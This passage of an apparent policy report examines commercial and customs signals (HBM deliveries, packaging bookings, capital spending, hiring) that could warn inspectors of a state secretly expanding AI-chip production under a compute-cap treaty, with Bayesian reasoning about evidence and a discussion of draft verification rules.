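From an individual order, however, a substrate maker can tell roughly how many accelerators its customer plans to build, because each accelerator needs exactly one substrate, designed for that particular package. The maker does not have to guess the number of memory stacks per accelerator. If a treaty inspectorate could see the order books of half a dozen substrate makers, it would have an independent check on HBM deliveries. The check would fail if a party had stockpiled substrates, which would be cheap to do. Epoch AI puts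 all the auxiliary parts of an accelerator at $250–800, so the parts for 144,000 accelerators would cost at most about $115 million.

### Who sees the contracts

| Commitment | Who knows at once | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly HBM deal | Memory maker and customer | An announcement in October, without volumes |
| Long-term memory agreement | The same two, and their banks | Number of agreements and some totals, each quarter |
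| Bonders for HBM | Machine maker and memory maker | South Korean filings within days, for large orders |
| CoWoS booking | TSMC and customer | Combined purchase obligations, each quarter |
| Substrate order | Board maker and customer | Monthly sales of Taiwanese board makers |
| Delivery of memory across a border | Customs offices and shippers | Trade statistics, within weeks |

Companies sometimes announce contracts themselves, which pleases investors. In June 2026, Nvidia and SK hynix announced a multi-year agreement to develop and supply memory together (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia and SK hynix ink multi-year memory co-development and supply agreement*). But a party planning a breakout would ask its suppliers to keep the contract secret.

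Customs data are harder to suppress. South Korea publishes provisional export figures every ten days, and analysts watch its memory exports to Taiwan because much of the HBM for TSMC's packaging lines goes there. But by the time the memory ships, only about two months of packaging remain. The data also don't cleanly separate HBM from other memory.

Trade-press reports and analysts' estimates fill many of the gaps and are fairly good for industry totals. Epoch AI's revenue-based estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafer shipments in 2025 were 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. For HBM, Epoch AI trusts its yearly totals more than its quarterly ones, because the makers don't consistently report HBM revenue. In October 2026 analysts disagreed about which HBM maker was ahead. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, though TrendForce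 had expected SK hynix to keep the dominant share in 2026.

A 10% error that an investor could tolerate is large for a monitor. Forecasts for TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 differ by 20,000 wafers a month, or about 285,000 Blackwell-sized accelerators. That is enough to reach the loosest training limit in about two weeks.

### Huawei's memory stock

Huawei's purchases of HBM show how these traces work when a buyer has reason to hurry. Until the end of 2024 Chinese companies could legally buy most HBM abroad. Samsung was struggling to sell its stacks to Western accelerator designers and had plenty to offer. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced controls on HBM exports to China, with full compliance due on 31 December. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China in total, seven million of them in that month. Other suppliers brought China's stock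 to 13 million.

Huawei's leading accelerator at the time, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million accelerators before packaging losses. The December shipments alone would be enough for 875,000.

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected export controls. SemiAnalysis published figures for the quantity in September 2025, about nine months after the December 2024 rush. Huawei could have had accelerators with that memory running by March 2025. Outsiders therefore had months of warning that a stock was growing, but they did not know how large it would be.

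Estimates of how many accelerators Huawei made from this stock differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends that year. SemiAnalysis put the number at 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Part of the gap may exist because SemiAnalysis includes accelerators made with the 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC in violation of export controls, while Kessler may have meant only those with Chinese dies. But SemiAnalysis also thought that SMIC could make dies for a million 910Cs in 2025, so a large disagreement remains.

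SemiAnalysis expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, but its own numbers leave some doubt. The 910C takes eight stacks and the older 910B takes four, so the Ascends it counts for 2024 and 2025 would have used eight or nine million stacks. That leaves four or five million, enough for another 500,000 to 600,000 910Cs. Other Chinese designers such as Cambricon may have used the rest, packaging losses may have been high, or some of the memory may still have been in storage.

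After using up its foreign stock, Huawei would depend on Chinese memory. SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, would produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so two million stacks would supply at most 250,000, and the upper figure presumably includes leftover stock. The forecast is compatible with figures from researchers cited by Tang and Tran, which imply that Chinese fabs would make fewer than 500,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H200 in 2026. But the CXMT forecast is more than a year old, and later in September 2025 Huawei announced that its next accelerators would use HBM of its own design, which could make the forecast too low.

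CXMT could potentially make far more than two million stacks. It was processing about 250,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2025, and SemiAnalysis calculates that less than half of its capacity could yield tens of millions of stacks a year. It lacked the machines to convert its lines to HBM, but in 2024 it had stockpiled years' worth of chipmaking equipment because it expected the United States to blacklist it. If that stockpile includes machines for making the vertical connections in HBM stacks, the clearest sign of an expansion would be equipment purchases from 2024.

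Revenue figures worked well as a sign in one case. SemiAnalysis found that two Taiwanese companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, had been supplying China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached, presumably so that the buyer could remove the memory and reuse it. SemiAnalysis says its exposure of the scheme ended the trade, and points to the companies' revenue, which returned to normal afterwards. Listed companies in Taiwan publish their sales every month, so an unexplained jump at a small distributor can show up within weeks. A larger company could have hidden the same sales much more easily.

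### Stocks of components

A party with enough HBM, finished logic dies and substrates in storage needs only packaging, so its lead time falls from about eight months to two. With the delays used above (three months until disclosure and two for analysis), the warning time is 2 − 3 − 2 = −3 months. The accelerators would be running three months before the analysis was finished.

HBM is also easy to store. A stack covers about 1.2 square centimetres and is less than a millimetre thick. The 1.2 million stacks for the loosest training limit would fit in one van, even in protective trays, and they need no power or cooling in storage. Accelerators already built into servers take up far more room.

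Companies routinely build up such stocks in the ordinary course of business. Epoch AI assumes that HBM made up about half of the data-centre share of Nvidia's raw materials in January 2026, which implies memory worth roughly $1.4 billion. At $15 a gigabyte, this would supply about 300,000 B300s, twice as many as the loosest limit requires. Nvidia's accounts at least show its total raw materials, whereas Google and Amazon have their accelerators made through partners, so unfinished chips and parts do not appear on their balance sheets.

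Stored memory becomes less useful with time. Accelerators designed for HBM4 cannot use HBM3E stacks, so a hoarder of HBM3E must also keep dies designed for it, or a fab that can still make them, and its accelerators fall further behind each year. The hoarder also needs a packaging line. American designers still depend mostly on Taiwan for advanced packaging, so TSMC would learn of the surge about two months before the first accelerators were ready. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu can package chips in China, so foreign suppliers would not learn of a surge there.

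Talks about a compute cap would probably last much longer than the 29 days between the announcement of the HBM controls and their compliance deadline, so every party would have time to stock up. To prevent this, the agreement would have to count HBM stacks, logic dies and finished accelerators on its first day. The memory makers could then report to an inspectorate each month how much they delivered to each customer. Three companies could account for almost all HBM made outside China, but CXMT and any other Chinese maker would have to report too.

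## Investment announcements and hiring

A chipmaker that expands has to pay for new capacity and hire people to run it. Outsiders can track much of this because listed companies report their spending and most employers advertise jobs. Spending plans can appear two years or more before the chips do. But the plans rarely show whether the chips will be accelerators, and the totals are so large that the cost of a surge in accelerator production could go unnoticed.

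### How spending plans become public

Capital spending is the money a company spends on assets that last for years, such as land, buildings and machines. Investors usually hear about it first through guidance, the company's forecast of its spending for the year. Boards authorise managers to commit money, often over several years. Companies report actual spending in their accounts a few weeks after each quarter ends.

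A large project may also need subsidies and permits, as Micron's plant in New York state did. Micron announced the plant in October 2022 and expected to start building in 2024. The US government completed the subsidy agreement in December 2024, the environmental review ended in November 2025, and Micron broke ground in January 2026. It expects the first output around 2030, so it announced the plant more than three years before construction began and about seven years before production is due.

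In Taiwan, companies may start building a fab before they announce it. 张 reports that TSMC said in October 2026 it would add another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan and start volume production there in the first half of 2028. Taiwanese fabs have recently taken about 21 months from the start of construction to production. At that pace, construction would have started between April and September 2026, before the announcement, unless TSMC is using a shell it already had. Satellite images might have shown this fab before TSMC announced it.

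Land purchases and permits can give earlier notice than investment announcements. In January 2026, TSMC had just bought a second large plot in Arizona and was applying for permits for a fourth fab and its first advanced packaging plant there, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Six months later, it announced a further $100 billion for Arizona. The packaging permit is the most informative of these signs, because a surge in US accelerator production currently depends on packaging in Taiwan.

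Bond issues are a weak warning sign while chipmakers have so much cash. TSMC sold bonds worth about $451 million in November 2026 to pay for green buildings and environmental measures, according to Eastmoney's *台积电发行148亿台币无担保债券 募资用于绿色能源及环保项目* (2026). That was less than 1% of its capital budget for the year, and the company held $126 billion in cash and securities. SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter alone (SK hynix, 2026) and had 114.5 trillion won (about $86 billion) in cash at the end of September (杨, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*, 2026). Either company could build several fabs without borrowing. A smaller firm might have to borrow, and its lenders would then ask what the money was for.

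### The plans for 2026 and 2027

TSMC spent $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. It raised its plan for 2026 twice during the year.

| Date in 2026 | Type of figure | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 January | Guidance for 2026 | $52–56 billion |
| 10 February | Board approval | $45.0 billion |
| April | Guidance for 2026 | High end of $52–56 billion |
| 12 May | Board approval | $31.3 billion |
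| 16 July | Guidance for 2026 | $60–64 billion |
| 11 August | Board approval | $29.4 billion |
| 15 October | Guidance for 2026 | Unchanged |
| 10 November | Board approval | $40.9 billion |

TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) reports the April guidance, and Evertiq's *TSMC board approves $45 billion for capacity expansion* (2026) reports the February approval. In May TSMC (2026) also approved up to $20 billion more for its Arizona subsidiary. The four approvals total $146.6 billion, more than twice the year's planned spending, because the company will spend the money over several years as it constructs buildings and receives machines. An analyst who mistook approvals for current spending would wrongly infer a surge.

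Board approvals can still point to higher spending before a company gives guidance. In October TSMC said it was too early to give a spending figure for 2027. Analysts' forecasts averaged $75 billion, and the Swiss bank UBS expected $90 billion. Less than four weeks after TSMC's statement, its board approved 2.7 times as much as it had in November 2025, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). That suggests another large increase, although a single approval can be unusually large because of timing.

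None of these figures covers accelerators alone. TSMC (2026) divided its August approval into three broad categories: advanced capacity, packaging together with older processes, and construction. It did not name any fabs. Its guidance allocates 10–20% of the 2026 budget, or about $6 billion to $13 billion, to a category that combines advanced packaging with testing, mask making and other items. That range is too wide to show how fast packaging is growing.

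The memory makers publish less about their future spending. SK hynix expects to spend much more in 2027 than in 2026, partly on its first fab in Yongin, South Korea, but 董's account of its October call gives no amount. Micron said in December 2025 that it would spend about $20 billion in the financial year ending in August 2026. Samsung planned to spend about 41 trillion won (roughly $29 billion) on its chip business in 2025, which includes logic chips as well as memory.

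### From money to chips

In January 2026, an analyst asked TSMC whether its higher spending would end the AI chip shortage in 2027. Chief executive C.C. Wei replied that it would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and a little in 2027, and that the real increase would come in 2028 and 2029. The lag for new fabs is therefore two to three years. It is shorter for machines installed in an existing cleanroom, but spending guidance does not separate the two.

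A dollar also buys less capacity than it used to. TSMC says each thousand wafers of monthly capacity costs substantially more for its 2-nanometre process than for 3-nanometre, and will cost more again for the next one. SK hynix warns investors that more investment and more fabs do not mean an equal increase in memory supply, because advanced products such as HBM take more processing. Chipmakers have a reason to stress this, since investors fear a glut, but costs are in fact rising. Spending could therefore grow by half while wafer output grows much less.

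A breakout could be cheap by the standards of these budgets. TSMC's original plan for Arizona, announced in 2020, allowed $12 billion for 20,000 wafers a month, or $600 million for each thousand. The single-scanner line in the earlier example handles about 4,000 wafers a month, enough to reach the loosest proposed training limit in about eight months. At that price it would cost

4 × $600 million = $2.4 billion

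The cost of the line would fit within the $4 billion gap between the top and bottom of TSMC's 2026 spending guidance. Prices have risen since 2020, but even if the line cost twice as much, it would use less than a tenth of the year's budget.

### Fabs that never came and output that nobody announced

Intel's project in Magdeburg, Germany, shows how misleading an investment announcement can be. In March 2022 Intel said it would build two fabs there for €17 billion, start construction in the first half of 2023 and begin production in 2027. In June 2023 it raised the planned investment to more than €30 billion, with nearly €10 billion of German subsidies. It postponed the project by about two years in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025 without building either fab.

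Investment announcements are more useful for choosing which sites to monitor by satellite than as evidence that chip capacity is growing. An analyst who relied on announcements and added Intel's planned plant in Magdeburg to a capacity forecast in 2022 would have kept it there for 30 months, until Intel announced the delay. Satellite images would have shown much sooner that construction had not started on schedule.

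TSMC's Arizona plans have some of the same uncertainty. The July announcement brought the company's promised investment there to $265 billion. According to TSMC's transcript, when analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said the company had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and customer demand.

Output can also grow before new fabs open. In January 2026 TSMC expected its sales to rise by close to 30% that year. By October it expected 44%, with no further change to its capital budget (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). On 2025 sales of $122 billion, the difference is about $17 billion. Hardly any of it can have come from the fabs in the 2026 budget. Some reflects prices and a shift toward more expensive products, and the rest came from fabs already under way and higher wafer output from existing lines.

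Wei mentioned that using AI in TSMC's own fabs might raise productivity by 1% or 2%, which he described as free to the company. TSMC makes nearly one million advanced wafers a quarter, so this would add 10,000 to 20,000 wafers a quarter, or logic for 100,000 to 200,000 accelerators at ten per wafer. A company would have no reason to announce a project for such a gain, and the gain would require no new building or machine that outsiders could notice.

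### What companies have to disclose

Under stock exchange rules, listed companies must publish their accounts and report important decisions promptly. TSMC announces its board approvals on the day of the meeting. American companies such as Micron and Intel generally have four business days to report major events listed in securities law. Once the board of one of these companies has voted, the delay before outsiders can see a trace (s) is only days.

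Disclosure rules are much weaker on future plans. No general rule requires a chipmaker to forecast its spending, so SK hynix can promise a large increase without giving an amount. Companies also do not have to say which customer a production line will serve.

TSMC knows far more than investors do, because it now discusses needs with customers two to three years in advance and talks to the cloud companies that buy from them. Wei says he believes each customer's forecast but not the total, because each customer is aggressive about its own growth. A monitor with access to those forecasts would learn much earlier than an investor which designer planned an unusual increase.

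Chinese companies vary in how much they disclose. SMIC, which is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, reports its total capital spending but not how much goes to the lines that make Huawei's accelerators. Huawei is unlisted, and its annual report contains little information about chip factories. Many of its suppliers are private. The memory maker CXMT disclosed little about its finances until December 2025, when it applied to sell shares in Shanghai and had to publish a prospectus.

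State investment also leaves some public records. China registered the third phase of its national chip investment fund in May 2024 with capital of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, and the company register listed the fund's shareholders. The registration showed that a large investment effort was coming, but not which factories would receive the money. Local governments publish construction tenders and environmental assessments for ordinary projects, but they could withhold them for a secret one.

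Spending figures mostly confirm what an analyst already knows from machine orders and satellite images. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in January 2026 that Micron was announcing a ground-breaking almost every week and that these led directly to shipments for ASML (Vifflin and Sterling, 2026). The ground-breaking, the budget and the machine order all come from one project, so they are not three independent signs of a surge. Spending figures are most useful when a company's spending rises but nobody can find the building or the machines, because the company may be hiding something.

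### Which workers come before the chips

Hiring starts early at a new site because training engineers takes longer than installing machines. The times below are rough estimates for a fab built on bare ground in about two years.

| Workers | When they start, before first production | Traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process engineers | 18–36 months | Job advertisements, visas, training at another fab |
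| Construction trades | 18–24 months | Contractors' advertisements, union notices, dormitories |
| Technicians | 6–12 months | Job advertisements, courses at local colleges |
| Equipment installers | 4–10 months | Suppliers' staff at the site, short-term visas |

TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than three years to go from the start of construction to high-volume production. In spring 2021, as construction was starting, the company began sending newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months of training, and about 600 eventually went. The first machines arrived in December 2022. In July 2023, TSMC postponed production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the equipment. It planned to bring in several hundred people from Taiwan, and local unions campaigned against their visas. High-volume production began in the last quarter of 2024.

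The first trainees left about three and a half years before the fab reached volume production, and the visa dispute came a little over a year before it. Neither gave earlier warning than the building site. But the training showed what the fab would make, which satellite images could not. The engineers trained in Tainan, at the fab where TSMC ran its 5-nanometre process, and engineers normally train on the process they will later run. A group of trainees at a CoWoS plant or on an HBM line would also point to accelerators.

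Job advertisements can be just as specific if they name an unusual skill. An advertisement for a "process engineer" could be for almost any chip, but one that requires experience stacking memory with thermocompression bonders suggests HBM. Advertisements usually appear within days of a decision to hire. Their number is a poor measure of expansion, though, because companies also advertise to replace people who leave, post the same job several times or recruit through agencies.

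The US Department of Labor publishes quarterly data on employers' applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use, including the job title and place of work. The data do not cover the type of visa involved in the Arizona dispute. Enrolment in college courses is an even less specific sign of hiring. Community colleges around Phoenix began teaching a ten-day course for chip technicians in 2022, but Intel was expanding in the same area, so higher enrolment could not show which company would hire the students.

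Equipment suppliers know where their engineers are working. In October 2022, the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. American toolmakers pulled staff out of the memory maker YMTC's fab, and newspapers reported it within days. A supplier should be just as aware when it suddenly sends engineers to a fab, but the press would be less likely to hear of it because ordinary installations aren't newsworthy.

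A small breakout might need hardly any hiring. TSMC expected its original Arizona fab, planned for 20,000 wafers a month, to employ 1,600 people. At the same ratio, a line for 4,000 wafers a month would need about 320. TSMC has more than 80,000 staff and could move that many from other lines without advertising any jobs.

### Job cuts at ASML

A fall in staff numbers is weak evidence that production is slowing. On 28 January 2026, ASML reported record quarterly orders and announced 1,700 job cuts, about 3.8% of its staff.

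ASML planned to remove 3,000 management posts and hire engineers, because its engineers had complained that the organisation was too complex and left them too little time for innovation. The cuts fell mostly on leaders of research and development departments in the Netherlands and the United States, according to The Standard (2026). The company raised its sales forecast for the year and was not preparing to build fewer machines.

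An automated system that tracked total employment at ASML would have recorded the company's largest job cut ever just as demand reached a record. Counting jobs by occupation would have avoided this misleading signal, because the cuts did not mainly target the people who assemble, ship and install machines, whose jobs are the relevant ones for detecting a production surge.

### Staff for idle lines

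Hiring is most valuable as a signal when a party needs no new machines or buildings, because machine orders and images of construction would then give no warning. To restart an idle production line, the party would still have to rehire technicians and engineers who had taken other jobs. Suppose rehiring them takes two months and making the first accelerators from new wafers takes another eight. If job advertisements appear in the first week and an analyst recognizes their significance two months later, the warning time is about 10 − 0 − 2 = 8 months.

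A party could remove this warning by keeping the crew on the payroll. It might say, perhaps truthfully, that they were maintaining the machines or making permitted chips. A compute cap that left idle lines in place would therefore need to limit how many trained workers could stay with them. Without that limit, the party would not need time to recall workers, and the warning time would fall to six months even if electricity use or deliveries revealed the restart on the first day.

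### China's secret EUV project

Reuters reported on 17 December 2025 that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished building a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei helped coordinate the companies and state institutes involved.

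Former ASML engineers were central to the work. In 2019, China had begun recruiting semiconductor experts from abroad with signing bonuses of three to five million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The project sought out recently retired engineers and scientists of Chinese origin. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and found former colleagues also working under aliases. A search of staff lists or professional networking sites would probably not have found them.

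Lin Nan, who had led work on light sources at ASML, moved to a state research institute in Shanghai, where Lin's team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. These public clues showed that China was gaining expertise in the hardest part of an EUV machine, but they did not reveal the prototype in Shenzhen. Reuters learned of the prototype from people with knowledge of the project, the kind of source whistleblower schemes try to encourage.

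The news became public roughly ten months after the prototype was finished and six years after the recruitment drive began, though intelligence agencies may have known earlier. The report still came two to five years before the first chips were expected, and large-scale production would take longer, so there was plenty of warning left. The delay was tolerable only because EUV machines are so hard to develop. If a party had instead restarted idle lines with a crew already in place, and nobody had learned of it for ten months, the first new accelerators would already have been running for about two months.

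## Telling a breakout from ordinary growth

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia and Google together shipped about 117,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2023 and just over a million in the third quarter of 2024. No compute cap existed then, so this surge was not a breakout. It is therefore a good test of the commercial signals, because it shows the order in which they moved and how much production can grow for innocent reasons.

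### What rose first in the boom

The first clear public sign was the sale of the accelerators themselves. In May 2023 Nvidia forecast quarterly sales of about $11 billion, roughly 50% more than analysts expected. Shipments of its H100 had already been rising for months. Investors had evidently not anticipated the forecast from suppliers' published orders.

The next sign came from packaging, when TSMC said in July 2023 that it planned to roughly double its CoWoS capacity. By the spring of 2024, SK hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make that year and most of what they could make in 2025. TSMC's capital spending did not rise until 2025, and ASML's orders did not reach a record until the last quarter of that year.

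| Year | Growth in new AI computing capacity | CoWoS wafers a month, year end | HBM market | TSMC capital spending | ASML bookings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | – | – | – | $36 billion | €31 billion |
| 2023 | About 6× | 13,000–16,000 | – | $30 billion | €20 billion |
| 2024 | About 2.5× | 35,000–40,000 | $18 billion | $30 billion | €19 billion |
| 2025 | About 2.5× | 65,000–75,000 | $35 billion | $41 billion | €28 billion |
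| 2026 | About 2.5× | 90,000–110,000 (forecast) | – | $60–64 billion (plan) | Not yet published |

The growth figures come from Epoch AI and compare the computing capacity chipmakers added each quarter with what they added a year earlier. From 2022 to 2024, spending at TSMC and orders at ASML both fell while accelerator output multiplied. An analyst relying on those two signals would have concluded that the industry was shrinking.

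The most striking case is the third quarter of 2024, when Nvidia and Google passed a million H100e a quarter. ASML booked only €2.6 billion of orders that quarter, about half of what analysts expected, according to DatacenterDynamics' *ASML only saw half of expected bookings in Q3 2024*. EUV machines accounted for €1.4 billion of that. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said customers were cautious and had delayed some investments, according to Bloomberg's *ASML CEO sees slow chip recovery extending well into 2025* (2024). The company's market value fell by more than €60 billion.

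As late as July 2025, Fouquet could not confirm that ASML would grow in 2026. He later said the industry had gone from doubt to chasing a backlog within about six months, according to 观点新媒体's *ASML总裁：AI机会确认 行业从增长停滞转为订单爆炸* (2026). That article appeared in October 2026, but the remark is probably older, because the six months fit better with the record orders at the end of 2025. Whichever date is right, lithography orders surged more than two and a half years after accelerator shipments did.

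Bookings had also raised false hopes before. Van Gerven (2025), in *ASML cautions against euphoria after solid quarter*, recalls that a similar jump at the end of 2023 led to optimism that lasted until the following October. Some disappointed investors sued.

### Why lithography orders came last

Accelerators need few scanners. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 3.2–3.5 million advanced logic wafers in the period that supplied 2025's accelerators, and that the four largest designers used about 12% of them, or roughly 400,000. On the assumptions used earlier, one EUV scanner can handle about 48,000 such wafers a year, so eight or nine scanners could have printed the logic for nearly all of those accelerators. At $200 million each, they would cost less than $2 billion, compared with the roughly €47 billion of orders ASML booked in 2024 and 2025 together.

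TSMC also had spare scanners. It had ordered many of them around 2021, when phones and PCs were selling well, and those markets then slumped. Although the lithography orders came before the accelerators, nobody could have read them as a warning, because the buyers were not planning for an AI boom.

Weak demand elsewhere hid whatever AI added to ASML's total. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported in late 2024 that logic chipmakers were postponing orders and that memory makers planned only limited additions. Heise pointed out that ASML's backlog could still keep its factories busy for the next few quarters.

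Epoch AI estimates that spending on components for AI chips rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Most of the increase went to parts that were in short supply. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of it, while logic dies accounted for only about $4 billion.

So growth started with spare capacity and moved up the supply chain as each stage filled up. A party with idle lines would probably expand in the same order, and a cap would leave more lines idle than the phone slump did. One unplanned boom is weak evidence, and a state preparing a breakout years ahead might well order scanners first. Still, monitors who relied mainly on lithography orders for warning in 2023 would have been years late.

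The boom also shows how fast ordinary growth can be. An alarm set to go off whenever new computing capacity doubled within a year would have sounded every year from 2023 to 2026. A single company's shipments can grow even faster. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to two million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful models. At that rate, Broadcom alone ships enough in about 15 days to reach the loosest proposed training limit.

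### How much an order should change an observer's mind

The boom suggests that a signal can point firmly to accelerators and still say little about a breakout. HBM goes almost entirely into accelerators, but in 2025 everyone who bought it had a lawful reason. What matters is how much more often the signal appears when a party is breaking out than when it is complying. This is the likelihood ratio:

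LR = P(signal if breaking out) / P(signal if complying)

Bayes' rule says how to use it. An observer starts with the odds of a breakout before seeing the signal and multiplies them by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × LR

Suppose a party places a large order for packaging machines under one of two compute caps. The first limits training but lets chip production grow as it did in 2026. The second limits training and freezes chip production.

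| | Production may grow | Production frozen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of such an order if breaking out | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of such an order if complying | 40% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 30 |
| Probability of a breakout before the order | 2% | 2% |
| Probability of a breakout after the order | 4% | 38% |

A probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. Under the freeze, the order raises them to 30 to 49, which is a probability of 30/79, or 38%. The machines and the buyer are the same in both cases, but the freeze makes the order informative because compliant parties rarely place one. This holds even though a violator would try harder to hide the order, which is why the figure is 60% instead of 80%.

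Whether a 38% chance of a breakout is enough to act on depends on the response. A government should act when the odds of a breakout exceed the harm from a false alarm divided by the benefit of catching a real one. If a needless inspection does one unit of harm and catching a breakout brings 20 units of benefit, an inspection is justified above a probability of about 5%. If wrongly imposed sanctions do 20 units of harm, sanctions are justified only above 50%. On these numbers, the order justifies an inspection under the freeze but does not quite justify one if production is allowed to grow.

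Seeing no order is weaker evidence than seeing one. Under the freeze, it lowers the probability of a breakout from 2% to 0.8%. If the violator is skilled enough that only one breakout in ten involves a visible order, the probability falls only to 1.8%. For a party restarting idle lines, seeing no order is almost no evidence against a breakout.

### Signals with a common cause

Between 2024 and 2026 CoWoS capacity, HBM sales, TSMC's spending and ASML's orders all rose because customers wanted more AI chips. Anyone who had seen one of them rise should have expected the others to rise too, so the four are not independent evidence of a breakout. If each had a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying them would give 16 and wrongly raise the probability of a breakout from 2% to 25%.

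The correct rule for two signals, A and B, is

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B, given A)

The second ratio is how much more likely B is under a breakout than under ordinary growth, once the observer knows about A. If a new packaging line always needs a building permit, whoever owns it, the permit's ratio after the machine order is 1, so the permit adds no evidence of a breakout.

The second ratio can be below 1. The machine order under the freeze had a ratio of 30. Suppose 90% of compliant buyers advertise jobs for the new line but only 50% of violators do, because the rest want to avoid attention. Seeing advertisements then gives a ratio of 50/90, which lowers the probability of a breakout from 38% to 25%. Seeing none gives a ratio of 50/10, or 5, which raises it to 75% instead. An analyst who simply counted warning signs would wrongly treat the openly advertised project as the more suspicious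 one.

Monitors should look for traces that an ordinary project would leave but the project in question has not. They should also prefer sources that would fail for different reasons. For example, a substrate maker's delivery records and a tip from a packaging engineer are a better pair than a company's budget and its machine orders.

### Early signals and specific ones

The signals described so far suggest a trade-off between early warning and specificity. An order for an EUV scanner can come two years before the first chips, but the scanner could be used to make phone processors. A shipment of HBM to a packaging plant is almost certainly for accelerators, but they may be only two months away. The trade-off exists because a company first buys land, buildings and scanners, which have many uses, and commits to a particular product only near the end.

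The boom complicates this trade-off, because HBM and packaging moved before lithography and capital spending did. The trade-off applies to a party that builds from the ground up. A party that starts with spare capacity skips the early, general steps, so the specific signals come first, though they still give little warning.

Some information is both early and specific, such as the forecasts that TSMC's customers give it, the training of packaging engineers, and South Korean filings on HBM bonders. Most of this information is private, so the trade-off between early and specific signs is partly a result of commercial secrecy. Inspectors with access to company records would face less of a trade-off than investors do.

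Monitors can also use early, general signals and more specific ones for different purposes. A new fab or a scanner order is enough to decide where to send inspectors, since an inspection is cheap, while sanctions can wait until there is a more specific signal. This works only if inspectors can get in quickly, because delays in access use up the time gained from the early signal.

### What a production cap would change

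Scher and colleagues set out the most detailed production rules in Article VI of their draft agreement. Monitoring starts with the fabrication of HBM and logic dies and continues through testing, packaging and assembly until the accelerators are installed in a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors cannot track has to stop making AI chips. Chip sales between members carry a presumption of approval, but each transfer of chipmaking equipment needs the consensus of the agreement's Executive Council, which considers whether the buyer might divert the machine or leave the agreement.

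A toolmaker's large shipment to a chipmaker is ordinary business today, so it doesn't show whether the buyer is planning a breakout. Article VI would make an unapproved shipment a violation, whatever the buyer meant to do with the machine.

The council may also limit yearly production to replacing ageing chips and expanding modestly. That would curb growth, but production would remain large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If chips last five years, replacing them takes about four million a year. Reaching the loosest training limit would take about 144,000 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, less than 4% of a year's permitted output. The market would also be unsettled for the first year or two, as companies cancelled orders, took delivery of memory they had already paid for and sold off machines.

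Inspectors would therefore have to count components. Suppose a packaging plant receives 32 million HBM stacks a year and puts eight in each accelerator. It assembles four million packages and reports that 95% of them work. If the true figure is 98%, the plant has 120,000 unreported accelerators, most of what the loosest limit requires. Both yields are normal, so the false figure would not stand out. To catch this, inspectors would have to count the failed packages and watch the plant destroy them. The draft already requires supervised destruction of broken and surplus AI chips, and counts them as working chips until they are destroyed.

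Two other paragraphs of Article VI look weaker. Monitoring ends once a plant has been repurposed under supervision, although a fab that has switched to phone chips could switch back. The article also lets members trade equipment for making advanced chips other than AI chips. Much of that equipment can also make AI chips, so what members could trade would depend on definitions that the draft leaves to a later annex. If negotiators classed a DUV scanner as ordinary equipment, it could move between members without approval and then be used to print accelerator dies.

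Scher and colleagues also consider banning all new AI chips. This would make the signals much easier to read, since nobody would have a lawful reason to order HBM for an accelerator. Inspectors would still have to check that fabs were making only other chips, and the world would lose the benefits of any safe uses of the new accelerators.

### Inspecting the plants

An appendix to Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification describes the ways a state could make AI chips in secret and pairs each with methods from arms control.

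| Way to cheat | How inspectors could detect it |
| --- | --- |
| Under-report the output of declared machines | Instruments on the machines or their power supply, records of materials bought, checks on everything leaving the plant |
| Run undeclared machines in a declared fab | Searches, comparison of the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, purchase records, checks at the gate |
| Build an undeclared fab | Satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspect sites |

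Baker offers this as a demonstration that the job could be done, not as a policy proposal. Baker finds at least five layers of defence against secret chips, including measures at data centres, and tentatively considers the system highly reliable. How much protection five layers give depends on whether they are independent. If three layers each missed one violation in ten, for unrelated reasons, together they would miss one in a thousand. But a state that controls the plant, the gate and the suppliers might defeat all three with a single command.

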